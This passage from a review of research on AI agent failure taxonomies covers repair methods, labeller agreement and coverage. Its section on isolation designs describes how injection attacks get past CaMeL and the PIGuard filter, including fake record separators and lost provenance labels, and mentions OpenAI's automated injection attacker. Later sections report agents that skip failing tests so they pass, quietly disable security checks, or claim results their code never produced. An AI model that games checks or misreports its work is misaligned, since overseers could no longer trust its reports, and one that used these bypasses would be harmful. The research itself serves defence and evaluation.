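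*BRIDGE* (2026) compares a list with a model of the system more directly. Its method repairs the points where one agent depends on another's work. Without repairs, the agents completed 63.3% of tasks. A plain checklist of requirements raised this to 68.9%, and a graph of which agent needed whose output raised it to 75.6%. The checklist often couldn't show whether an earlier agent had failed to deliver something or had already supplied it. The results somewhat support the systems-safety view that engineers should start from their own system, although the checklist contained requirements, not known failures.

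The same study suggests that repairs can do harm. When the software intervened at every opportunity, the success rate fell to 56.7%, below the rate with no repairs, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Luan and colleagues tested their targeted repair on runs that had already failed, whereas a tool that monitors live agents would also interrupt some that were about to succeed.

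### Isolation designs under attack

The most useful measurements of design patterns are of CaMeL, a system that combines the code-then-execute and dual LLM patterns. One model writes a program, and another extracts values from untrusted text. Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant text in the data.

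*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) attacked CaMeL with false data instead of false instructions. For instance, an attacker can add fake separators to a message so that part of it looks like a different record. Without isolation, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 25.0% when the two models were separated but had no further protection. Even with this separation, the model that reads the text can extract the wrong value, which the program then uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had predicted this weakness for the dual LLM pattern.

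CaMeL can also track where each value came from and stop untrusted values from reaching sensitive actions. But the researchers found that the tracking label disappeared when the second model extracted a value from a tool's response, so the security rules no longer applied. This fault was in the code, not the pattern, and an ordinary test of the agent's features wouldn't reveal it. A developer who follows a catalogue therefore still has to implement the pattern correctly.

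Isolation substantially increases token use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. A simpler defence that cleans each tool's results used about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent and 2.67 times as many output tokens. The paper reports similar or better security for the cleaner, but if the cleaner misses an attack, the agent can still act on it.

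CaMeL's effect on task success depends on how its tools are described. Its planning model has to write code that processes a tool's results before seeing them, so it must know their format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that neither the original nor the extended version did reasonably well until the researchers added these formats to the tool descriptions. They consider this a modest, one-time job. A catalogue entry ought to mention this step, because a developer who skipped it might conclude that the pattern doesn't work.

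Results from older models may also overstate how much isolation adds today. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced that rate to zero, but it also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated to get past the filter then succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without it. A low success rate for fixed attacks therefore isn't a good reason to do without isolation, and a fair test of any defence has to let the attacker adapt.

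The same study supports the advice to settle as many details as possible before the agent reads untrusted data. In the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

### Which planning pattern to use

Patterns can also make a large difference to ordinary performance. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared four ways of planning: fixing the plan in advance, working step by step, breaking the task into a hierarchy, and searching among alternatives. In the baseline system, the agent wrote a plan and then acted freely. Adding software that carried out each kind of plan in its own way raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set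 of software repairs.

Search worked best for the household tasks and the hierarchy for software repairs, but the best pattern also varied between models on the same tasks, and the models didn't reliably choose it themselves. Catalogues describe when to use a pattern mainly in terms of the task, so an entry that was right for last year's model could be wrong for its successor. Developers therefore need to test the alternatives on their own agent.

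### The missing experiment

These studies test repairs and patterns that experts had already chosen. None compares agents built by developers given a catalogue with agents built by developers without one. The closest precedent is the student experiment on security patterns, which found no difference.

A suitable experiment would start with, say, 80 professional developers and one agent that handles email and files. Someone who hasn't written any of the catalogues would plant several weaknesses in the agent, including some that no catalogue lists. The researchers would assign the developers at random to four groups of 20. One group would get a pattern catalogue, another a failure taxonomy, another a guide to STPA, and the last only ordinary documentation. Everyone would have the same traces of failed runs, one day to read their material and improve the agent, and the same budget for model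 calls.

The researchers would then run every finished agent many times on tasks that the developers hadn't seen, and measure:

- the share of ordinary tasks it completes
- how often it does something harmful, both by accident and under attacks that adapt to its defences
- how it handles the planted weaknesses that no catalogue lists
- what each run costs, and how often the agent interrupts its user
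- whether another developer can later add a feature without breaking a safeguard

The number of developers would matter more than the number of runs. If each group has $k$ developers, each agent runs $m$ times, the true success rates of the agents have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within a group, and the average success rate is $p$, the standard error of the difference between two groups is roughly

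$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points and $p$ is 60%. With 20 developers per group and 100 runs per agent, the standard error is 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point improvement about four times in five. Ten times as many runs would only reduce it to 3.2 points, but twice as many developers would reduce it to 2.5. Studying rare harms would require more developers and more runs.

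Coding agents could replace the developers, which would make hundreds of repetitions affordable. But their models were probably trained on the main catalogues, so a group given no catalogue could still use many of the patterns. Some human developers would know them too, so the researchers should test all participants for familiarity with the patterns beforehand.

Every group would have the same traces, so the experiment could also separate the value of a taxonomy from the value of reading about failures. If the taxonomy group did no better than the group with only documentation, the traces were probably enough. If the catalogue groups fixed more of the listed weaknesses but fewer of the others, that would be the first direct evidence for critics' fear that lists turn into checklists.

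## Do different people apply the labels the same way?

When a team counts failures to decide what to fix first, its priorities can depend on who labels the traces, because two careful people may label the same traces differently. Researchers check for this by having several people label the same cases independently and measuring how often they agree.

### How kappa corrects for chance

Raw agreement can be misleading because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two raters who rarely mark anything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

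$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters check 100 traces for one failure mode.

| | Second rater marks it | Second rater rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| First rater marks it | 15 | 5 |
| First rater rejects it | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 traces, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Each rater marks 20 traces. If they had placed their marks at random, both would mark a given trace with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

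Now suppose the failure is rarer. Both raters mark it in one trace, neither marks it in 89, and they still disagree on ten, with each rater marking five that the other doesn't. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but kappa falls to 0.11 because they agree on only one of the 11 traces that either of them marked.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters and use the same scale. Krippendorff's usual thresholds are 0.80 for reliable labels and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, but these are conventions.

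### Agreement among the people who wrote MAST

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement while their three annotators were still revising MAST's definitions. The annotators worked through three rounds of five traces each and spent about ten hours in discussion in total. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds.

This shows that people who know the definitions well can apply them consistently, but newcomers working only from the printed definitions might apply them differently. After ten hours of discussion, the annotators probably shared many assumptions that the definitions don't state, such as how far an agent can stray from its task before its work counts as "task derailment". They also took the traces from the collection they had used to build the taxonomy, and they stopped revising the taxonomy once agreement was high.

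They then ran another round on traces from two systems that had not been used to build MAST, this time without changing the definitions. Kappa was 0.79. This is better evidence, although the annotators were probably already familiar with MAST.

The o1 model, which labelled most of the final collection, had a kappa with the human annotators of 0.58 without labelled examples in its prompt and 0.77 with them. Its accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, but a model that never reported a failure would have been right about 84% of the time, because the annotators marked a failure in only about 16% of their decisions (a figure implied by the published error rates).

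When given examples, o1 found 77% of the failures that the annotators had marked, but it also reported a failure in roughly 3% of the decisions where they saw none. If these rates held for every mode, nearly four in five of its reports of a mode that occurs in one trace in a hundred would be false. The smallest percentages in MAST, such as the 0.8% for information withholding, are therefore the least trustworthy.

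### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) aimed to compare how often different models show "compositional collapse", in which a model notices an essential detail of a problem and later drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted school maths problems in 11 languages, producing 2,316 usable answers. The models answered single questions without tools, so they weren't agents, but the labelling worked much as it does for agent traces. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every answer and quoted any evidence of collapse, of "reasoning drift" (a sound start that a later error spoils), or of broken formatting. By the judge's labels, collapse was the most common failure in all 12 models.

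This result depended on the order of two tests. Half of the failures (775 of 1,546) contained evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. The software tested each failure for one category at a time, starting with collapse, and assigned the first category that matched. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common category in 11 of the 12 models. Only Claude Sonnet 5, which had judged its own answers, kept the same most common category. Across all possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures.

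Native speakers of the 11 languages then reviewed 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether an answer was wrong (kappa 0.932), but much less on whether the 142 answers they considered wrong showed collapse (kappa 0.093). The judge reported collapse in 94 of the 142 and the reviewers in 52, but both reported it in only 38.

To test whether the category was too vague to use, Beesetty had a second group of native speakers label the same 142 answers, and then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word.

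| Raters compared on collapse | Kappa |
|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 0.659 |
| First reviewers and original judge | 0.074 |
| Second reviewers and original judge | 0.094 |
| First reviewers and judge with the reviewers' instructions | 0.537 |
| Second reviewers and judge with the reviewers' instructions | 0.636 |
| The same judge with the two sets of instructions | 0.197 |

The reviewers could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the model once it had their instructions. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from the judge's prompt. It differed from the reviewers' instructions in four ways:

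- It counted details that the model had invented, as well as ones it had noticed.
- It asked for evidence of every failure, while the reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about collapse.
- It gave no example.
- It told the judge to compare the answer with the reference answer.

Beesetty can't tell which of these mattered most.

The 0.659 leaves out 21 answers that the second reviewers marked as unclear, and counting those as collapse would reduce it to 0.467. Both groups also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. Still, these reviewers had only a short definition and no meetings to settle their differences, so their results are probably a better guide to how closely newcomers might agree than MAST's 0.88 is.

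Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed more with the original judge (0.333) than with either group of people (0.064 and 0.090). Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that their labels match the ones people would choose.

### The mistranslated puppies

The original judge reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. Beesetty read the cases behind this gap and found an error in two translations of a test problem. The problem asks what share of puppies have spots. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". The reference answer is 801 spotted puppies out of 900, or 89%, while the translations support only 99 out of 900, or 11%.

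None of the 12 models solved any of these problems in either language, and many of them reasoned correctly from the text to an answer of 11%. The judge had the reference answer and reported collapse in 27 of the 32 answers that people also reviewed. The two groups of native speakers reported it in four and eight of those answers. One reviewer noted, without being asked, that a model had counted no spots on Ibrahim's puppies because the question didn't mention any.

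Without these two problems, the judge reported collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers. The mistranslation doesn't explain all the disagreement, because kappa was still only 0.18 on the remaining cases. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed the mistranslation because all the numbers were correct.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models:

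- **Change the order of the tests.** If the leading category changes, report how many failures contain any evidence for each category instead.
- **Report how many cases fit more than one category.** The more there are, the less a single label means.
- **Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.** An early sample covered six languages, mostly ones in which the models did well. In that sample, the judge and the reviewers reported collapse at almost the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), so the problem was invisible.
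- **Trace any consistent difference between raters to the cases that cause it.** The cause may be the test and not the raters.

The first two take almost no extra work because they reuse existing labels. The study covers only one category, one judge and eight kinds of maths problem. Its warning plausibly applies to agent taxonomies too, but nobody has tested this yet. A team that asks a model for one "primary" failure per trace could easily have the same problem.

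### Labelling long agent traces

Someone who labels an agent trace often has to find the failure before naming it. Luan and colleagues had three annotators independently label every run in SymFail, the dataset of 536 failed runs they used to test repairs. Fleiss' kappa for the primary category was 0.62. All three annotators chose the same step as the point of failure in 74% of runs. They agreed on everything, including the step and the full set of categories, in only 39%.

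(The 0.62 may itself be wrong. Raw agreement on the primary category was 90%, and the two figures are compatible only if one category received at least 73% of the annotators' choices. In the final annotations, the most common category has 38%, and the reported changes between the two stages seem too few to explain the difference.)

Agreement was lowest for repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.37, while the other three categories scored between 0.69 and 0.72. This category combines two MAST modes, step repetition and not knowing when to stop, so it would cover the coding agent that keeps running its tests after a timeout. It is easy to see that two calls are identical, but harder to decide when another attempt stops being reasonable. Luan and colleagues count repetition only once the trace has established that the current plan can't succeed, so they exclude a single justified retry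 or a retry with new arguments. If a test server might recover at any moment, sensible people could decide that retrying has become unreasonable at the third attempt or the tenth.

A fourth annotator made the final decisions, changing 23 of the 210 annotations on which the other three had fully agreed and adding the repetition label to 86 runs where none of them had used it. These changes either corrected mistakes that all three had made or made the labels less accurate. A second adjudicator would have helped to settle which.

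For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems and asked annotators which agent or component was responsible for each failure and at which step. Before any discussion, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the final labels are unanimous.

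The annotators also had a rule for assigning blame, which defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the checker is responsible, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Another team might reasonably blame the first mistake. The annotators within each team could agree perfectly, and the two teams could still blame different agents for the same run.

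Missing evidence also makes labelling harder. An older dataset, Who&When, records each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably assign blame in at least 21% of its 184 failures. In their own data, a model found the decisive step 30% of the time with full traces, but 17% of the time without the agents' inputs or a description of the system.

### Trained accident investigators

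Safety engineers have studied this problem for longer. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels, from one person's unsafe act up to the influence of the organisation. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course classify 95 short statements of causes from real accident reports. Agreement (alpha) was 0.79 for the level and 0.67 for the category, and ranged from 0.46 to 0.82 across individual categories.

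In one statement, a forklift driver underestimated a container's weight and the forklift tipped over. About 73% of participants called this a perceptual error, 20% a decision error and 7% a skill-based error. All three are defensible, because the statement doesn't explain how the driver made the estimate. Decision errors and skill-based errors, two of the weakest categories, differ in how much conscious thought went into the act, which a one-sentence description of the cause rarely reveals. MAST has similar distinctions. When information goes missing between two agents, one may have withheld it, the other may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it.

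In the journal version, which has the same title, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) conclude that HFACS is reliable. Ergai is less confident in the dissertation, where he calls it a "cause for considerable concern" that five of the 19 categories fell below the threshold. The dissertation's reading is more useful to someone who needs a particular category, because the average doesn't show whether that category is one of the five.

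Training probably makes a large difference. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study of military air traffic control, found low agreement on categories among both controllers and human factors specialists. Ergai reports that agreement there was nearly 50 percentage points lower and suggests that training may explain the gap, because those participants had taught themselves from a workbook. Engineers who learn an agent taxonomy from a paper or a website are in much the same position. They also have to find the causes in a long trace, whereas Ergai's participants were given the causes.

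### Why one figure for a whole taxonomy can mislead

The US Department of Defense uses a version of HFACS with almost 150 extra subcategories. In a letter to a journal, Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected to a review that had counted three studies of this version as evidence of reliability. Overall agreement in those studies was acceptable, but largely because raters agreed in rejecting subcategories that clearly didn't apply. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped using the system for two classes of ground accident because it was unreliable. Scott Shappell, one of the creators of HFACS, replied that the extra subcategories were at fault, not the original 19. Both could be right, since finer distinctions give raters more chances to disagree.

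Kappa doesn't fully correct for chance agreement if researchers calculate it for all categories together. Suppose two raters know that one failure mode occurs in about 90% of traces and another in about 5%, and they assign labels at random in those proportions without reading the traces. Kappa is zero for each mode separately. But if a researcher pools the decisions for both modes, the raters agree 86% of the time and chance agreement appears to be only 50%. Kappa is then 0.72, although the raters have shown only that they know which mode is common.

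Taxonomies therefore need a separate kappa for each failure mode. Luan and colleagues found the category with weak agreement by calculating kappa for each category, which a single overall figure such as MAST's 0.88 wouldn't have revealed.

### Two hospital teams with different lists

In an FMEA, a team must identify failures as well as rate them, which leaves more room for disagreement. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), two teams of seven from hospitals in the same English trust analysed the use of two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys. Each team met four times for 90 minutes.

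The teams described the process in much the same way. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams gave none of the 17 the same priority number. Some of the differences were large:

| Failure | First team's priority number | Second team's priority number |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| The drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
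| The doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| The nurse gives the drug at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |

The second team's numbers for the shared failures added up to nearly four times the first team's. The ranking matters more than the totals, and the two teams' top fives didn't overlap at all. The first team's were about prescribing and monitoring, while three of the second team's were about giving the drug. A hospital would have spent its money on different problems depending on which list it followed.

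The membership of the teams may explain part of the difference. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate stage. The second had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review twice. A team listing what could go wrong with an agent would probably show the same tendency, with security specialists thinking of attacks and product managers thinking of confused users.

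*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. For the other 13, the teams' ratings of severity and probability did not correlate significantly with those in the reports. The teams expected most of these failures to happen at least monthly, while the people reporting the incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

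The incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff report few of their errors. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which reporting systems captured only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records. So the teams may have been right about how often things go wrong. But under-reporting doesn't explain the missing entries, since the missed doses did happen. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a similar result at a British radiotherapy centre, where the FMEA had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

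### Consistent labels and real causes

Both hospital teams left out missed doses, so they agreed on that point and were both wrong. Agreement is necessary, because a count that changes with the labeller is a poor basis for deciding what to fix. But people can agree for reasons unrelated to causes. For example, two annotators could sort failed runs by whether the trace has more than 100 steps. Their kappa would be 1, but the labels wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix.

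The reviewers and the judge almost always agreed on which answers were wrong. On the puppy problem, they all used the same faulty reference answer, so they marked the answer 11% wrong even though it was correct for the question as translated.

Luan and colleagues describe their categories as observable symptoms, not causes, so two annotators can agree that a coding agent repeated itself without knowing whether the harness or the model caused it. To find out, a developer would have to turn off the harness's automatic retries and see whether the repetition stops.

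## Do the lists cover new failures?

Consistent labels don't help with failures that a list leaves out, such as the hospital teams' missed doses. The coverage of a taxonomy is the share of observed failures that people can classify without adding a category:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures that fit an existing category}}{\text{all failures observed}}$$

Both numbers depend on choices. Researchers decide where to look for failures, and they decide how loosely a failure may fit.

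### From 1,593 records to 65 types

The most detailed evidence on coverage comes from *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, published in October 2026 by Xin Li, Rami Bahsoon and Tao Chen of the University of Birmingham. They extracted 397 records of agent failures from research papers published in the five years to mid-2025. They named each recurring mechanism, merged names that meant the same thing, and split failures that looked alike but had different causes or remedies.

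They then tested this draft on bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub. Keyword searches returned 5,313 distinct items, and 467 of these contributed at least one failure. Many contained several, so a language model that hadn't seen the taxonomy split them into single faults, and the researchers checked the divisions. This gave 1,196 records from 229 projects. The researchers set aside records that didn't fit the draft and added a type only when several of these misfits shared a mechanism. They relabelled the earlier records after every change and stopped when no recurring misfits remained.

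The finished list has 65 types in 16 families. Each GitHub record also has labels for what was responsible (the agent, something outside it, or both), the stage of the work, and the ability involved.

In a pilot, agreement between annotators was poor (kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4), largely because they read the boundaries between types differently. The team rewrote the rules, and a second annotator then labelled 150 GitHub failures independently. Kappa ranged from 0.65 for the type of failure to 0.71 for what was responsible. That is respectable with 65 types to choose from, but 0.65 is just below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. A language model agreed with the first annotator more closely (0.81) than the second annotator did, possibly because software, including a language model, had suggested labels during the original coding.

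### What MAST leaves out

Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 failure modes. Types with no MAST counterpart accounted for 63% of the GitHub records and 67% of the records from papers.

As a check, they inspected 50 random GitHub records one by one and judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them. Matching by type had put 33 of the same 50 outside MAST. The two methods agreed on only 36 records, which implies that both placed 29 outside MAST and seven inside. The kappa is about 0.32, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the 29 records that both methods placed outside MAST are still more than half the sample.

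Cemri and colleagues built MAST from conversations among agents, and none of its modes describes an outside service that stops working. Such failures make up 26% of the GitHub records, so they presumably account for much of the gap. All 14 MAST modes have a place in the Birmingham list, but MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. Li and colleagues also warn that a broader list isn't necessarily more accurate for diagnosis. They suggest having people label the same cases with both lists and comparing how well they agree and which repairs they choose.

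### Papers and bug reports contain different failures

The Birmingham records differ sharply by source. The table gives each type's share of the records from papers and from GitHub.

| Type of failure | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input has the wrong format | 0% | 5.4% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
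| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

More than three quarters of the GitHub failures arose while the agent was carrying out its work, compared with less than a third of those from papers. The difference remained when the researchers left out the ten largest projects, and when they kept only papers that studied language-model agents empirically.

Real agents may still often plan badly. A developer whose agent crashes on a changed interface gets an error message to paste into a bug report, whereas a poor plan may produce a mediocre result that nobody reports. Researchers often test agents in environments where the tools reliably respond. Li and colleagues also searched for words such as "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which made them more likely to find failures described in those words. They treat the shares as evidence of which failures each source makes visible, not of how often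 each kind of failure occurs.

The sources used to build a list can affect which types of failure it includes. None of the 65 input-format failures came from the papers, so a taxonomy built from the papers alone would probably have left out that type.

### The test with a frozen list

Li and colleagues then froze the taxonomy and repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026. Twelve new studies met their criteria and supplied 69 failure records, of which 68 fitted an existing type. The exception was "context collapse", which they consider a candidate for a new type within the existing families.

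Freezing the list before testing it on new records was good practice, because nobody could then adjust a definition to fit a record that didn't match. But the new records came only from papers, which had already proved a poor guide to what developers report. A list with no type for badly formatted input might have passed the same test. The study's newest GitHub records are from August 2025, months before OpenClaw launched.

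The sample is also small. If a new kind of failure makes up 1% of records, the chance that 69 independent records contain no example is

$$0.99^{69} \approx 50\%$$

Records from the same paper tend to be similar, so the true chance of missing it is probably higher. Li and colleagues don't report annotator agreement for these 69 records. With a kappa of 0.65 on type, two annotators might agree that a record fits but assign it to different types.

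### Broad categories are easy to fill

A taxonomy with broad enough categories would cover any failure, and the Birmingham list has a milder version of this problem. It includes three general types for failures whose source is clear but whose details aren't, and one of them contains 77 GitHub records. Li and colleagues evidently didn't use these types for everything, since they could have put context collapse in one. But they don't report how many of the 68 successes were assigned to the general types.

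*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* claims that five types cover more than 130 failure descriptions from other lists, including Microsoft's. But it defines silent failures as ones that happen without an attacker, and much of Microsoft's list is about attacks.

Cemri and colleagues used AdaMAST, the software that derives a taxonomy from an agent's own traces, to produce lists for six kinds of task. They measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both lists. The average was 0.14, which is what two lists of 20 entries would score if they shared five. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers grouped the entries into broad families. Comparing only the families would therefore lead a reader to conclude that a general list suits most agents, while comparing the entries would suggest that each agent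 needs its own.

Broader categories are less useful for working out what to fix. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared specific, software-generated descriptions of agents' failures with a fixed taxonomy. One category, "instruction violation", contained 107 separate groups of failures. A new instruction violation would count as covered, but the label would hardly narrow the search for a repair.

### Failures in tasks that succeeded

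Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built the taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents* from complaints, whereas most agent taxonomies start from runs that failed a test. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents written on eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted a list of categories from 120 posts that described failures, then had a language model search increasingly large samples for missing categories. The final taxonomy, called MANDATE, has 23 categories, six of which were added through this search.

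They wanted to know how agents behave when people delegate work to them, so they left out cases where an agent simply couldn't do the task. Many of the failures they list could therefore occur in a run that passes a benchmark. One agent was asked to make failing tests pass and marked them to be skipped. Another called a language model 50 times for a job that a simple lookup could have done. A third started rewriting a document when the user wanted only advice. Some of these could fit MAST's mode for disobeying the task specification, but MAST has no mode for an agent that does a task correctly but uses far more resources than it needs.

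The largest category, "unbounded or idle execution", accounts for 15.4% of the reported failures and would include the coding agent's retry loop. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

Complaints also miss some failures, as a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users showed. The researchers first asked each person to recall a failure, and the answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read examples from five categories, and every category had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a category appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

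Participants generally expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Users are unlikely to complain about an agent that quietly disables a security check, so a list built from complaints will tend to under-represent such failures and may omit some entirely. Mittal and colleagues accept this limitation and present MANDATE as a method to repeat rather than a final list.

### Failures between agents

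*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that debate a question before answering it. From 7,300 attempts at tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and coding, it selected 3,211 in which the agents were still wrong after more than one round. Its taxonomy has six broad categories, each with finer labels. The two most common finer labels were keeping a wrong view of the problem despite correction (62.1% of the failed debates) and agreeing too early (59.6%). MAST has a failure mode for ignoring another agent's input, but none that obviously covers agreeing too early.

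In their coverage test, three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong before they saw the taxonomy, a step the Birmingham test lacks. This matters because people who have a list in front of them may notice only what is on it. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted a fine label, and most of the rest fitted a broad category, bringing the total to 98.1%. But the 200 debates came from the collection that the researchers had used to build the taxonomy, so the test measures how well the list covers the failures it came from.

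High coverage also doesn't show which errors matter. When software labelled 500 successful debates without knowing the outcome, it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing appeared in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures.

Pitre and colleagues say they didn't study agents that work through shared files, memory or long sequences of tools. Their list and the Birmingham list therefore have different gaps, and a team whose agents both debate and use tools would need parts of each.

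### New abilities

A taxonomy that fits today's failures may fit next year's less well, partly because agents take on new kinds of work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined agents that carry out research projects from the first idea to the written paper. They ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks and derived 45 failure patterns from the results.

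Some of these patterns can be found only by comparing the final report with the code, data and logs. For example, an agent may state a result that its code doesn't produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. A language model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had marked, while an agent that could open the files and run the code found 80.7%. An agent that only answers questions produces no code or data that could contradict its answer, so a list built from such agents would be unlikely to include this failure.

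New designs also create failures. Cemri and colleagues point out that nobody can list the failures of a role before a system has that role. AdaMAST found 13 role-specific failure modes in one programming system with several specialised agents, and none in a simpler system that only solved and checked problems. Microsoft's seven additions after 14 months fit this explanation, since several concern tools and protocols that had only recently become common.

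But new abilities don't necessarily require new broad categories. "Goal drift", one of the patterns in research agents, is close to MAST's "task derailment", and the one failure that didn't fit in the Birmingham test didn't need a new broad category. The details of a list probably go out of date much faster than its broad categories.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers have a reason to look for whatever a list leaves out, because defenders test for the attacks they know. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated attacker for the company's own browser agent. The attacker is a model trained to plant malicious instructions, and it tries an attack in simulation, observes how the agent responds, and refines the attack. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said the attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither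 the company's human red-teaming nor outside reports.

This shows that known attacks were an incomplete guide and that an attacker with enough computing power can find new ones. It doesn't show that criminals study published taxonomies and exploit the gaps. The new strategies were still prompt injections, so they would fit existing categories on OWASP's and Microsoft's lists. The examples and tests under each category go out of date before the category itself does. A team could have an entry for prompt injection, pass every test it knows for that entry, and still be open to a prompt injection that those tests don't include.

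### Better models

Improved models make some categories of failure rare, which can lower the share of failures a list covers even if no new kind appears. Suppose a list covers 90 of an agent's 100 failures. A better model then prevents 60 of the covered failures and none of the others. The list now covers 30 of the remaining 40, so its coverage has dropped from 90% to 75%.

Several studies have found that the mix of failures changes in this way. On Reddit, the share of complaints about agents ignoring instructions or departing from plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% in 18 months, while the share about wasted time and money grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them bigger tasks. When Cemri and colleagues used AdaMAST to improve a system for Olympiad problems, 12 of the 28 failure modes eventually stopped appearing,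 but the others appeared more often, so the total number of failure labels per round stayed roughly constant.

The same happens with models that are not part of an agent. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that newer models eliminate whole categories of error, and that the remaining errors shift to narrow scientific specialities. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of problems reported by users of open-source models, the typical complaint shifted from crashes in earlier versions to subtly wrong output in later ones.

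Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison, in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. Their agents had to find a value hidden in a small simulated network, complete several other steps, and then use the value to reach a final result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed because it kept trying to log in to one service instead of exploring the others. The researchers wrote a hint that explained which service was which, and compared it with an irrelevant message of the same length. They later repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same tasks, messages and analysis, which they had fixed before seeing any of its results.

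| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, irrelevant message | 57 of 87 | 90 of 91 |
| Found the value, hint | 83 of 87 | 72 of 91 |
| Finished the task after finding the value, all runs | 205 of 210 | 90 of 249 |

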